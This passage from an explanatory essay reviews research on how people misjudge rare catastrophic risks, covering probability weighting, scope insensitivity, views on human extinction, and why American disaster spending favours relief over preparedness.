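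For a 1% chance of a loss, 0.01^0.69 is 0.0417 and 0.99^0.69 is 0.9931. Their sum is 1.0348, and raising it to the power 1/0.69 gives 1.0508. The weight is 0.0417 / 1.0508, or about 4%.

| Stated probability of a loss | Decision weight |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 99% | 95% |

If people value money in proportion to its amount, they should therefore pay about four times the expected loss to avoid a 1% risk. This fits the cash answers in the shock experiment quite well. The formula gives 79 cents to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18.90 to avoid a 99% chance, and people offered $1 and $18. For the shock, people offered $7 to avoid a 1% chance and $10 to avoid a 99% chance, far from the 79 cents and $18.77 that the same weights give if avoiding a certain shock is worth $19.86.

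The weights also imply that people will pay more to eliminate a risk than to reduce it by the same amount. Suppose someone must play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver and can pay to have one bullet removed. Going from four bullets to three and going from one to none both lower the chance of death by about 17 percentage points, but the first lowers the decision weight by 11 points and the second by 23. Most people say they would pay more to remove the only bullet. This preference would make people less willing to pay for most protection from catastrophes, which reduces a risk without eliminating it.

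Prospect theory has held up better than the kiss experiment. Researchers asked more than 4,000 people in 19 countries the questions from Kahneman and Tversky's original paper and found the same tendencies on 16 of the 17 questions, according to IPS News' *The science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020). The probability weights may also apply to pain. At a hospital in Atlanta, 37 volunteers chose between real electric shocks to the foot, such as a one-in-six chance of a strong shock or a one-in-three chance of a weaker one. Their median g was 0.685, almost the same as for money. But the smallest probability was one in six, so the experiment could not show what happens at 1%.

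The formula is uncertain for small probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman said it fitted reasonably well between 5% and 95%, which excludes 1%. The students they tested treated a 1% chance of losing $400 like a certain loss of $14, which is 3.5 times the expected loss. They treated a 1% chance of losing $200 like a certain loss of $3, which is 1.5 times the expected loss. For a probability of one in a million, the formula gives a weight 72 times the probability, but no data support using it there.

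Overweighting small chances leads to overreaction. If everyone behaved this way, households on flood plains would be eager to insure and governments would spend heavily on asteroid defense. The theory needs a further step to explain neglect.

### Bids of nothing and bids of too much

People may treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) proposed this explanation after a series of laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. It also offered another explanation, that each additional dollar of loss hurts less than the one before, which would make large losses seem less worth insuring against.

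A 1993 experiment that Sunstein cites gives good evidence for a threshold. People bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. The average bid was near the expected loss at every probability except 1%, where some people bid nothing and others bid much more than the expected loss of 4 cents. The researchers then raised the loss to $40 and ran fifty rounds at 1%. The split persisted throughout, perhaps because people learned little from the rounds. At 1%, there is a 60% chance that fifty rounds will pass without a loss.

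A threshold combined with prospect theory would produce such a split. Suppose half the bidders treat 1% as zero and the other half give it a weight of 4%. Against a $40 loss, the first half bid nothing and the second half bid $1.60, four times the expected loss of 40 cents. The average bid of 80 cents would make people look mildly overcautious, although nobody bids that amount. Tversky and Kahneman's data include a similar minority. Most of their students preferred a certain loss to a small chance of a larger one, but two of the 25 took the gamble in 80% of such choices.

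*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes an insurance experiment with larger stakes and much smaller probabilities. Many people would pay nothing, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. Because the stakes were larger, it is less likely that this split arises only because people don't think carefully about 4 cents.

Ignoring a small risk can also be reasonable. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, suggested that people weigh risks correctly but need time and effort to discover the true probability of a rare event. If that effort is likely to outweigh the benefit of the insurance, it is sensible not to look. This would produce a threshold without any psychological error, and insurers or regulators could lower it by making the odds easier to find. This explanation cannot account for the zero bids in the laboratory, where people already knew the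 odds.

Ignoring a small risk may be sensible for a household but wrong for a government. Sunstein gives the example of a one-in-500,000 risk, which one person may do best to ignore. If 200 million people face it, about 400 will be harmed. Officials who apply the threshold they use in their private lives to their work will neglect such risks.

### What decides between indifference and alarm

A disaster in the news can push a risk over the threshold, as the jump in flood insurance after a flood suggests. Sunstein describes such risks as coming "on-screen". People who thought they were safe now think they are unsafe, although the probability may have changed very little.

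Anger at whoever caused the risk has a similar effect. Peter Sandman and colleagues compared reactions to radiation from nuclear waste, which a company or government imposes, with reactions to radon, a natural gas that seeps into basements. People felt more threatened by the waste and were more willing to act against it, even when the risk was identical. The difference was about as large as the effect of a 4,000-fold increase in risk. Comparisons with everyday risks reduced the difference, but only to the equivalent of a 2,000-fold increase.

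Naming a specific danger can also raise what people will pay to insure against it. Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, found that people would pay more for flight insurance covering terrorism than for insurance covering every cause of death, even though the broader policy includes terrorism and so must be worth at least as much. The word "terrorism" probably brought a picture to mind that "all causes" did not.

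Stating the odds over a longer period can lift them above the threshold. In one study, 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt after learning that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip. Three trips a day for fifty years add up to about 55,000 trips and a total chance of about 1.4%. The advice to state flood odds over 25 years relies on the same effect.

Vague odds seem to cause more concern than exact ones. In the insurance experiment with larger stakes, fewer people refused to pay when the probability was uncertain, and the rest offered more. The economist Kip Viscusi found that when industry and government gave conflicting estimates of a risk, people gave more weight to the higher one, whichever side it came from. Even reassurance can increase concern, because discussing a remote danger makes it easier to picture. These results seem to conflict with the idea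 that people neglect uncommons risks, since experts rarely agree on the odds of such risks. But the results apply only to people who are already paying attention to the danger.

### Overreaction to feared risks

Zeckhauser and Sunstein thought researchers had concentrated too much on inaction. They argued that people and governments often overreact to frightening, improbable dangers, especially when officials can take credit for acting. One of their examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission expected the radiation to cause less than one case of cancer. According to Zeckhauser and Sunstein, the accident nevertheless ended construction of new nuclear plants in the United States for thirty years, and air pollution from the coal and oil plants built instead surely did more harm. In 2002, when snipers were shooting people around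 Washington, some residents drove long distances to buy petrol in Virginia, which almost certainly put them in more danger.

These cases are not a fair sample of rare risks, because Zeckhauser and Sunstein chose ones in which the public had reacted. Each began with an event that people could see on the news, and there is no such event for a catastrophe that has never happened. Zeckhauser and Sunstein acknowledge that hindsight can make a precaution look excessive when the country was merely lucky, and that some measures are worthwhile because they calm people down. People may also overreact without disregarding probability, because they have the odds wrong or because somebody else will pay for the protection they demand.

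Probability neglect can thus account for both the overreaction to Three Mile Island and the lack of interest in asteroids, but only if something else, such as a vivid event, explains why one danger crossed the threshold and the other did not. The experiments also involved small losses of money, brief shocks and the health of one person, so applying their results to the death of billions assumes that people treat the odds of a global catastrophe in much the same way.

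Sunstein advises a government that wants people to worry more about a real danger to describe the worst case and leave out the statistics. But this works just as well for a trivial danger. American agencies once had to discuss the worst case in their environmental impact statements, but the government dropped the requirement, apparently because it feared that people would overreact. Agencies may now leave out unlikely events that are too remote and speculative. Zeckhauser and Sunstein found this reasonable, and gave a major asteroid hitting the Earth in the next year as an example of a risk too low for worst-case analysis. By Posner's figures, however, the expected loss from a two-kilometre asteroid is 6,000 deaths a year.

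## Scope experiments: from drowned birds to human extinction

Scope insensitivity means insensitivity to the number of victims. Researchers test for it by asking what people would pay to prevent the same kind of harm at different scales.

### The bird survey

The best-known experiment on scope followed the wreck of the tanker Exxon Valdez, which spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. Exxon expected the authorities to claim damages for harm to wildlife that most Americans would never see. Economists price such harm using contingent valuation, a survey method in which people state how much they would pay for an improvement. Exxon hired economists to examine whether the method gives valid answers.

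For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues gave questionnaires to 1,205 shoppers at two malls in Georgia. The shoppers read that migrating waterfowl were dying in ponds of waste oil, and that a new regulation could make the owners cover the ponds with wire netting. Each shopper read that the netting would save either 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year, and then stated the most their household would agree to pay for this each year through higher prices.

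On average, they offered $80, $78 and $88. The median offer was $25 in all three groups. A simple formula can express how little the number of birds mattered:

payment = k × Nᵇ

Here N is the number of birds, k is a constant and b measures how sensitive the payment is to N. Payments rise in proportion to the number of birds if b is 1 and don't change with it if b is 0. Between the smallest and largest groups, N rose a hundredfold and the average payment rose by 10%, so b is log 1.1 / log 100, or about 0.02. With that value of b, ten times as many birds would add 5% to the payment.

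Individual answers varied so widely that the survey could have missed a true difference of up to about $37 between answers for the smallest and largest numbers of birds. Even that would be an increase of less than 50% for a hundred times as many birds.

The survey's wording may have contributed to the result. Shoppers also read that the dying birds made up "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent" of the region's waterfowl, which may all have sounded small. In pretests, people had often tried to estimate what a policy would cost instead of what it was worth to them. The researchers added a sentence to discourage this, but anyone who still did it had no reason to offer more to save more birds. Exxon stood to gain if the method failed, although Desvousges later wrote that the result was a surprise.

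*Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) collected results from other surveys that varied the amount of a good. The table adds the value of b that each result implies.

| What people valued | Increase in amount | Increase in payment | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds saved from oil ponds | 100 times | 10% | 0.02 |
| Protected wilderness areas in four American states | 57 times | 28% | 0.06 |
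| Reduction in the risk from chlorinated drinking water | 600 times | 300% | 0.22 |
| Non-fatal road injuries prevented in Britain | 3 times | 29% | 0.23 |

### Why the number matters so little

Kahneman and colleagues argued that people who have to value a large group think of a typical member instead. The story of the oil ponds brings to mind an exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers, and people offer an amount that reflects how they feel about that bird. The same image comes to mind whether 2,000 or 200,000 birds are dying.

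People do not always ignore the number, however. In an unpublished experiment, Kahneman and Ritov described falls in the population of various species in a nature reserve. People would give more when the fall was larger, and the increase was about the same for popular and unpopular species. If people had multiplied the value of one animal by the number lost, the increase would have been greater for the popular species. They seem to have treated the size of the loss as one more feature of the problem and added an amount for it.

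Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch had earlier suggested that people are buying moral satisfaction, the good feeling of contributing to a cause. A donor may get as much of it from saving 2,000 birds as from saving 200,000. In a survey of 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum, some people stated what they would pay towards solving various public problems, and others rated the satisfaction they would expect from contributing. Both groups put the 37 problems in much the same order (rank correlation 0.84). But stated payments were just as closely correlated with political support for each solution, so the survey results don't isolate moral satisfaction as the reason people pay.

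Paul Slovic's explanation is psychic numbing, the loss of feeling that underlies what Wiener calls mass numbing. *Psychic Numbing and Genocide* (Slovic, 2006) uses it to explain why good people ignore mass murder. *Valuing life* (Slovic, 2024) connects it with prospect theory, in which each further loss counts for less than the one before.

Part of this numbing may resemble ordinary perception, in which a candle brightens a dark room but makes no visible difference in sunlight. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) describes experiments in which people judged the size of death tolls from wars. The perceived loss grew as the death toll raised to the power of 0.32, so ten times as many deaths seemed only about twice as large a loss. When the researchers presented the same tolls as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, making judgments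 almost proportional to the number of deaths.

Numbing of this strength does not fully explain the bird survey's results. With an exponent of 0.32, a hundredfold increase in birds would have raised the average payment from $80 to about $350. Judgment by a typical image fits the results better, because it predicts almost no response to the number of birds.

### The refugee camps

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues also tested whether people value saving human lives less when more people are in danger. They told 162 students that a small country could send a water-purification plane to camps for Rwandan refugees, many of whom had a deadly disease. The plane would keep about 1,500 people alive each day, whichever camp it went to. On a scale from 0 to 8, students rated the benefit at 6.5 on average for camps of 11,000 people and 4.5 for camps of 250,000. They were willing to send the plane to the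 small camps 93% of the time and to the large ones 59% of the time. These figures exclude students who mistakenly thought the plane would save more lives in a small camp.

The students' preference for small camps does not appear to come from a practical worry, though one could justify it, since scarce water might start a riot in a large camp or the disease might spread again. If students had been thinking of this, they should have marked the large camps down most when little other aid had arrived, and they did not. In an earlier version of the experiment with 54 students, 44% said outright that it was better to save 4,500 lives in a small camp than in a large one.

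Students seem to have cared about the share of victims saved as well as the number. This would make people undervalue a measure that saves a million lives in a catastrophe that kills billions, because the share saved is small, but not a measure that prevents the whole catastrophe, which saves 100%.

The effect weakened when students could compare programmes directly. In another experiment, 165 students stated how many lives a new treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million. About two-thirds demanded more lives when the disease killed more people. The median answer in this group was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. But when the students saw three treatments side by side, with the number of lives each would save, most ranked the one that would save the most lives first.

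### The reply from valuation economists

Richard Carson, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, has long defended contingent valuation against criticism based on the bird survey. He argues that many well-designed surveys find that people will pay more for more of a good, and that failures to find this often come from poor technique. Shoppers filled in the bird survey's questionnaires by themselves in about ten minutes, and 29% of the answers had to be discarded. Carson's own survey on haze in the Grand Canyon used in-person interviews about a place most Americans know, and about 10% of the answers were discarded.

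Economic theory also does not require payments to rise in proportion to the amount of a good. *Contingent Valuation*, which Carson co-wrote as an overview of the method, defines the value of an improvement as the most a person would pay to obtain it. By this definition, someone can reasonably value the hundredth clean lake less than the first. This defence is weaker for human lives, unless one thinks the hundredth person matters less than the first.

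Kahneman and colleagues were not convinced by Carson's evidence. In one of Carson's surveys, people offered more to restore two species of fish and two of birds around Los Angeles harbour than to restore the fish alone. But the fish were obscure, and the birds were the bald eagle and the peregrine falcon. People may have offered more because they cared more about eagles, so the result doesn't show that they were sensitive to numbers.

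The disagreement is partly about how much sensitivity is enough. A survey passes the usual test if people offer more for a larger amount and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In the drinking-water study, which Carson and a colleague cited in their defence, payments clearly rose, but only fourfold for a reduction in risk 600 times as large. Kahneman and colleagues favour a stricter test, in which the price of two goods together must equal the price of one plus what people would pay for the other once they have the first. They doubt that any survey will reliably pass it. In one case, people would pay $85 to protect Alaska's coast from oil spills when asked about it alone, but only 29 cents when they had to divide a sum among environmental programmes.

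People's sensitivity to scope depends heavily on how a survey is designed. They are least sensitive when each person sees only one amount and cannot easily tell whether it is large. They respond more when they see several amounts, because they notice the number and can compare it with the others. Kevin Boyle, one of the economists behind the bird survey, noted in a foreword to its 2010 edition that shoppers can usually compare goods, while his respondents could not. Many economists have since switched to choice experiments, in which people choose among options with different levels of damage. These tend to show more sensitivity to scope, but may also overstate what people would really pay.

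The public usually hears about catastrophes one at a time, as the shoppers heard about the birds. A news story about an asteroid seldom compares its possible death toll with that of a flood or a pandemic. Surveys that present one case at a time are the least likely to find sensitivity to scale, but they are probably closer to how most people hear about these risks. A government that ranks several dangers together could take more account of their relative scale.

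### One large disaster or many small ones

Measured by expected loss, a one-in-a-thousand chance of 1,000 deaths is as bad as one certain death. Some nuclear engineers argued in the 1970s that the public fears the rare large disaster more. But when Rheinberger and Treich (2016) reviewed the experimental evidence in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, people were more willing to accept the rare large disaster in 13 of the 19 results they list. People were less willing in three, and the other three were mixed.

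In one of these studies, 222 people considered accidents on the London Underground. Only 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. Rheinberger's own study of road accidents produced an exponent of 0.84, so an accident with twice as many deaths counted as about 1.8 times as bad. People were far more sensitive to the number of deaths in this study than to the number of birds in the bird survey, perhaps because they were comparing accidents of different sizes.

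Numbing is only one possible reason for these choices. People also dislike condemning particular individuals to death, and may prefer a gamble in which everyone shares the same fate. Some of Rheinberger's participants thought that officials should answer for repeated small accidents but regarded a rare large one as bad luck. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the example of a family of four who must fly when one of the four available planes has a hidden defect. Each person's chance of death is the same however they divide themselves among the planes, but flying together is the better risk because it leaves no one in the family to grieve.

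The results also depend on wording. In a problem by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme leaves exactly 400 dead, and another carries a two-thirds chance that all 600 die. 78% of people chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths, but 28% did when they were described as lives saved.

One exception in the review involved nuclear accidents, and another involved a group of 22 senior French officials. The nuclear result fits the evidence that people overreact to risks they dread. Most of the other studies involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, so they may reveal little about attitudes to global catastrophe. Sunstein considered a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths, which has the same expected loss as 200 certain deaths. He thought the possible loss of most of the American population deserved priority, but worried that it would get the least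 priority.

### How bad people think extinction would be

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because survivors could rebuild civilisation and only extinction would end humanity's future.

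Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a similar question to the public, using 80% instead of 99% to make recovery more plausible. They first asked people to rank no catastrophe, a catastrophe killing 80% of people, and extinction from best to worst. Most ranked them in that order, and the researchers then asked those people whether the difference between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third was greater. The table shows the share who chose the difference between the 80% catastrophe and extinction.

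| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% | not tested |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not tested |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not tested |
| Survivors' descendants have a long and very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

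The answers to the plain question do not show insensitivity to numbers. With 8 billion people alive, the 80% catastrophe kills 6.4 billion, and extinction kills 1.6 billion more. Someone who counts only these deaths should say, as the majority did, that the difference between no catastrophe and the 80% one is greater. That answer leaves out the people who would have lived later. If they count equally, and the survivors of the 80% catastrophe would eventually have more than 4.8 billion descendants, extinction adds the greater loss. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, 4.8 billion people are born in less than forty years.

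Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on the immediate victims and forget the long term. The zebra version supports this, since people presumably feel less for zebras. The sterility version, in which nobody dies, had a clear effect in Britain, but the effect in America was smaller and not statistically significant. Reminding people only that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived roughly doubled the share who saw extinction as uniquely bad.

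The effect of the very good future is harder to interpret. People who had not read about it may have thought about the long term but expected it to be mediocre. In a separate survey, Americans on average expected the future to be about as good as the present. About half the British respondents and most of the Americans kept the majority's answer after the reminder. Some of them may believe that people who are never born lose nothing, which is a moral position rather than an oversight. Of 28 people who considered reducing the risk of such catastrophes the most important cause, 24 saw extinction as uniquely bad without a prompt.

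### Follow-up research on priorities

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people want more done about the risk. About two-thirds of American participants and 70% of Chinese participants said that extinction within a century would be bad. The median estimate of its probability was 5% in the United States and 15% in China. With 8 billion people alive, a 5% chance is an expected loss of 400 million lives, even without counting future generations.

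When asked about extinction alone, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. Another group ranked it among eight issues and placed it sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American participant said extinction would have to be 30% likely to deserve first place, and the median Chinese participant said 40%.

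The researchers then tried to make the scale of extinction clearer to 1,000 Americans. Half first considered a risk to a city of one million people and stated how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. Extinction would kill 8,000 times as many people as the loss of the city, so anyone who goes by expected deaths should set a threshold 8,000 times lower. Even someone who required certainty before prioritizing the city should require only about a 0.01% chance of extinction. The lower threshold did not detectably change how people divided resources between extinction and other problems.

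In a further experiment, some of the 568 American participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by its harm, and most could do it correctly in practice problems. The training lowered their median estimate of the probability of extinction from 12% to 5%, but did not change the threshold or the priority they gave to extinction. Some may have doubted that anyone knew how to reduce the risk, and others may have cared more about people who are suffering now.

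Coleman and colleagues' results cast some doubt on their suggestion that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. On a scale from −3 to +3, where positive numbers favour work on extinction, people who received no special instruction averaged +0.5 in the city experiment and −0.7 in the training experiment. The two questionnaires introduced the subject differently, and people in the city experiment had just been asked to imagine a risk that would kill everyone on Earth.

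## American disaster spending: what voters reward

People who want protection from disasters depend on politicians to fund it, and politicians have to win elections. An American president serves a four-year term, but a levee may stand for decades before a serious flood tests it. A politician who understands the danger may still put off building the levee, because the money is spent before the next election and the benefit probably comes after it. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, suggest that countries may prepare too little for disasters because politicians have short time horizons, or because voters don't want the spending.

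Researchers can examine both possibilities in the United States because the federal government records its disaster spending by county, which lets them compare it with how each county voted. The spending covers preparedness, meaning measures taken before a disaster to prevent or limit it, and relief, meaning help afterwards for those hit.

### Votes for relief, none for preparedness

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, made this comparison for American counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief included compensation for lost crops, grants to families and debris removal. Preparedness included flood control, firefighter training, and planning for earthquakes and hurricanes. Between 1985 and 2004, natural disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion in damage a year. The federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief,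 about 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparedness.

Preparedness spending fell relative to relief over the period. In the three years before the 1988 election, the government spent 28 cents on preparedness for each dollar of relief. Before the 2004 election it spent 1 cent, or 5 cents including fire department grants, which mostly concerned terrorism. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told Healy and Malhotra that the emphasis on relief had grown partly because criticism after the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew focused on failures to help the victims.

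They measured the effect of spending on votes using the share won by the president's party in each county. They allowed for the party's previous result there, the damage from recent disasters, lasting differences between counties and the national swing in each election. Counties that received more relief gave the president's party more votes. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 a person added about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, and the difference between the effects of the two kinds of spending was much too large to be due to chance.

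However, presidents gave a county 1.8% more relief for each additional percentage point of the vote their party had won there at the previous election. Controlling for that result should remove much of this bias, but perhaps not all of it. Relief does not always win votes. The government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, but the Republicans lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters remembered the news coverage of the bungled early response better than the money that followed.

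### How much a dollar of preparedness saves

A lack of votes for preparedness matters more if the spending works. Healy and Malhotra compared the disaster damage in each county with federal spending on preparedness there over the previous two election cycles, allowing for relief and earlier damage. A 1% increase in preparedness went with a 0.105% reduction in damage during the next cycle. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle across the country, and preparedness spending over the two preceding cycles averaged $670 million. The saving from a 1% increase is therefore:

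Damage avoided: 0.01 × 0.105 × $47.0 billion = $49.4 million

Extra spending: 0.01 × $670 million = $6.7 million

Damage avoided per dollar: $49.4 million / $6.7 million = $7.37

This counts only one four-year election cycle, and a flood wall keeps working for longer than that. To include later cycles, they assumed that the protection wears out by 6% a year and that money could earn 4% a year elsewhere. Together these divide the value of the benefit by about 1.48 every four years. The total value of a dollar of preparedness is then:

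$7.37/1.48 + $7.37/1.48² + $7.37/1.48³ + … = $7.37/0.48 ≈ $15

The estimate is rough. Given the statistical margin of error on the 0.105% figure, each dollar could have saved between about $1.60 and $13 in one cycle. The estimate is also an average over all the government's spending, and one more dollar would save less than that average if officials fund the most urgent projects first. Even if the next dollar saved only a fifth as much as the average, it would still avoid about $3 of damage, so by the standard of expected loss the government was probably neglecting preparedness.

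Healy and Malhotra gave the example of 2000, when an extra $1 a person for disaster preparedness would have cost $291 million. If that money had been as effective as the average dollar spent on preparedness, the net gain would have been about $4 billion. The government would still have spent more than ten times as much on relief.

### Tests of short-sightedness and slow credit

Healy and Malhotra tested two versions of the idea that voters caused the problem by thinking only about the short term, and found support for neither, even though the title of their article calls voters myopic.

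Voters do not seem to respond mainly to what a government has done lately, because relief in the year before an election won about as many votes as relief spread over three years. Delayed credit also does not seem to explain why voters fail to reward preparedness spending. A project begun under one president may not be finished until the next is in office, but about 45% of preparedness spending went to projects that started and finished within a single presidential term. These projects reduced damage about as well as the rest, and voters did not reward them either. By "myopic", the two researchers meant only that voters seemed unwilling to spend money on a disaster before it happened.

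Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, such as a payment to a farmer whose crops had failed, but not collective relief, such as money for a town to clear its debris. Short terms of office don't easily explain this, because a town benefits from cleared roads well before the next election. The finding fits better with the idea that spending wins votes when the people who benefit know who they are. Healy and Malhotra could not tell whether the same applies to preparedness, since only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals.

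Their tests do not rule out every version of the short-terms explanation. Even if a levee is finished by election day, voters cannot see its benefit until the river rises. The researchers did check whether preparedness in one term won votes in the next, after a disaster had struck, and found no sign that it did. But by then the party that paid for the work had sometimes left office. Politicians may also put off preparing because they believe voters are short-sighted, whether or not this is true.

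### What people say they want

Healy and Malhotra studied how people voted and did not ask them what they wanted. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) argues that political scientists were wrong to conclude from such results that the public does not care about prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the 2021 survey, 69% said the government should put prevention first, and 20% said relief. Clear majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in the government also chose prevention.

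Survey answers can be shallow, so the researchers looked for signs that people meant what they said. Before explaining the difference between prevention and relief, they asked people to write what they thought about disaster spending. Prevention came up in 30% of the answers and relief in 33%. The researchers used the 2023 survey to check whether the Covid-19 pandemic had produced the result. Support for putting prevention first was about five percentage points lower than in 2021 but remained strong for both natural disasters and epidemics.

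The researchers also tested whether opposing arguments would change people's minds. Everyone read nine arguments for putting prevention first and ten for putting relief first, in random order, and rated their agreement with each priority after reading the arguments for it. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement with putting prevention first averaged 0.80 among people who had read only the arguments for prevention, and 0.72 among those who had already read the arguments for relief. The equivalent averages for putting relief first were 0.61 and 0.55, so prevention kept its lead. But the middle of the scale is 0.5, so people on average leaned towards agreeing with both priorities, which contradict each other. Some of them probably agreed with whichever priority they had just read arguments for.

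Bechtel and Mannino found a more even division when they asked a sample of Americans to split an imaginary $100 million between preparedness and relief. The median person gave 48% to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino interpret this as reluctance to invest for the long term, while Gilens and colleagues interpret it as support for preparedness. The second reading seems more reasonable given actual budgets. Between 1985 and 2010, federal authorities spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness, so preparedness received only about 3% of the total.

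Bechtel and Mannino also looked at what makes people favour preparedness. The most patient group gave preparedness only about two percentage points more than the least patient, far too little to explain a thirtyfold gap in spending. Information mattered somewhat more than patience. People who read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion gave preparedness about $5 million more than the $44 million average of those who had not.

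Having lived through a disaster made no difference, whether measured by people's own reports or by official records of damage and injuries in their county. This is surprising given the evidence that floods lead people to buy insurance. Experience may lead people to protect their own homes without changing their views on public budgets. The question also covered the previous ten years, long enough for a flood's effect on insurance sales to disappear.

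### Hypothetical governors and real ballots

Gilens and colleagues tested whether support for prevention would affect votes by asking people to imagine a governor running for re-election. In some versions, the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention or relief. In others, the governor had not raised spending, to avoid those tax increases and cuts. Each person considered all four versions. The table shows the average willingness to vote for the governor, from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely).

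| Type of spending | Governor raised it | Governor did not raise it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Relief | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.04 |

Raising spending on prevention gained the governor more than three times as much support as raising spending on relief. The share of people who would definitely vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

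This is the opposite of what Healy and Malhotra found in real elections. One likely reason is that the survey told people what the governor had done about prevention, which voters seldom know. Another is that nobody in the survey had just lost a house or received a cheque. In the published questionnaire, the questions about governors also come after arguments for each priority, including one that a dollar of prevention saves $15, and few voters will have read such an argument before voting.

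Ballot measures are one test of whether people will vote for actual spending. Gilens and colleagues searched for state measures on preparing for natural disasters between 1990 and 2022, leaving out those that were part of larger building programmes. State legislatures had put eleven of these measures to voters at general elections. Voters approved nine, or 82%, compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures put to voters at general elections between 1990 and 2016. For example, New Jersey voters agreed to borrow $400 million for dams and flood control, and Texas voters agreed to put about $800 million into flood projects.

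These results show that voters will sometimes pay for prevention, but they are weak evidence that prevention is unusually popular. One more defeat would have put the approval rate below 75%. Legislatures may also propose such measures when they expect to win, often after a disaster. Some of the measures are only loosely about prevention. One let Louisiana use a reserve fund to cover its costs in federally declared disasters, which sounds more like relief.

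California's Proposition 1E shows how much timing can matter. Experts had called the state's Central Valley levees a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but large-scale action came only after Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64% of California's voters approved about $4 billion of borrowing for flood control. The measure won 67% in Los Angeles County, which most of the work would not protect, so voters were not just looking after themselves. Availability probably helped, since supporters invoked Katrina in their ballot argument. Concern faded quickly in New Orleans itself. In late 2006, 30% of residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By the middle of 2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two questions were worded differently, but that is unlikely to account for so large a fall.

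For both surveys by Gilens and colleagues, a company recruited participants to match the American population on characteristics such as age, education and party, but did not draw them at random. People who agree to take surveys may differ from other Americans in ways that weighting cannot correct. The main questions were also about prevention in general, which is easier to favour than a particular dam. In the study by Bechtel and Mannino, more than 30% of people opposed a local flood dam or were indifferent to it, although it would save more than it cost.

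### Why popular spending gets so little money

If most people favour prevention, it may still get little funding because they do not see it being done. Television crews film helicopters rescuing people from roofs, but rarely workers reinforcing a floodwall. The results for the hypothetical governors support this explanation, because prevention won votes once people knew about it. So does Project Impact, a FEMA programme of the late 1990s that gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in preparing for disasters. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democrats' vote share was 1.9% higher in the counties that took part than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, since those counties may have differed in other ways. They also found that larger preparedness projects won no more votes than small ones, but they did not measure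 news coverage, and a large project can get little of it.

Another possibility is that politicians misjudge what voters want. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) surveyed the public and state legislators for *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but legislators said they were less responsive to attentive voters on preparedness than on relief. The 2035 Initiative's policy brief on this research, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, adds that legislators typically think the public cares more about relief. Gilens and colleagues cite a study in which Canadian local politicians were more willing to make long-term investments if they believed voters look beyond the short term.

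In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Nicholas Short, one of the researchers behind the two surveys, tells officials they are wrong to fear that voters will punish them for spending on prevention. Short thinks a backlash is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, has support from both parties and is clearly explained. The advice has become more urgent for state and local officials because recent federal funding cuts have left them to cover more of the costs.

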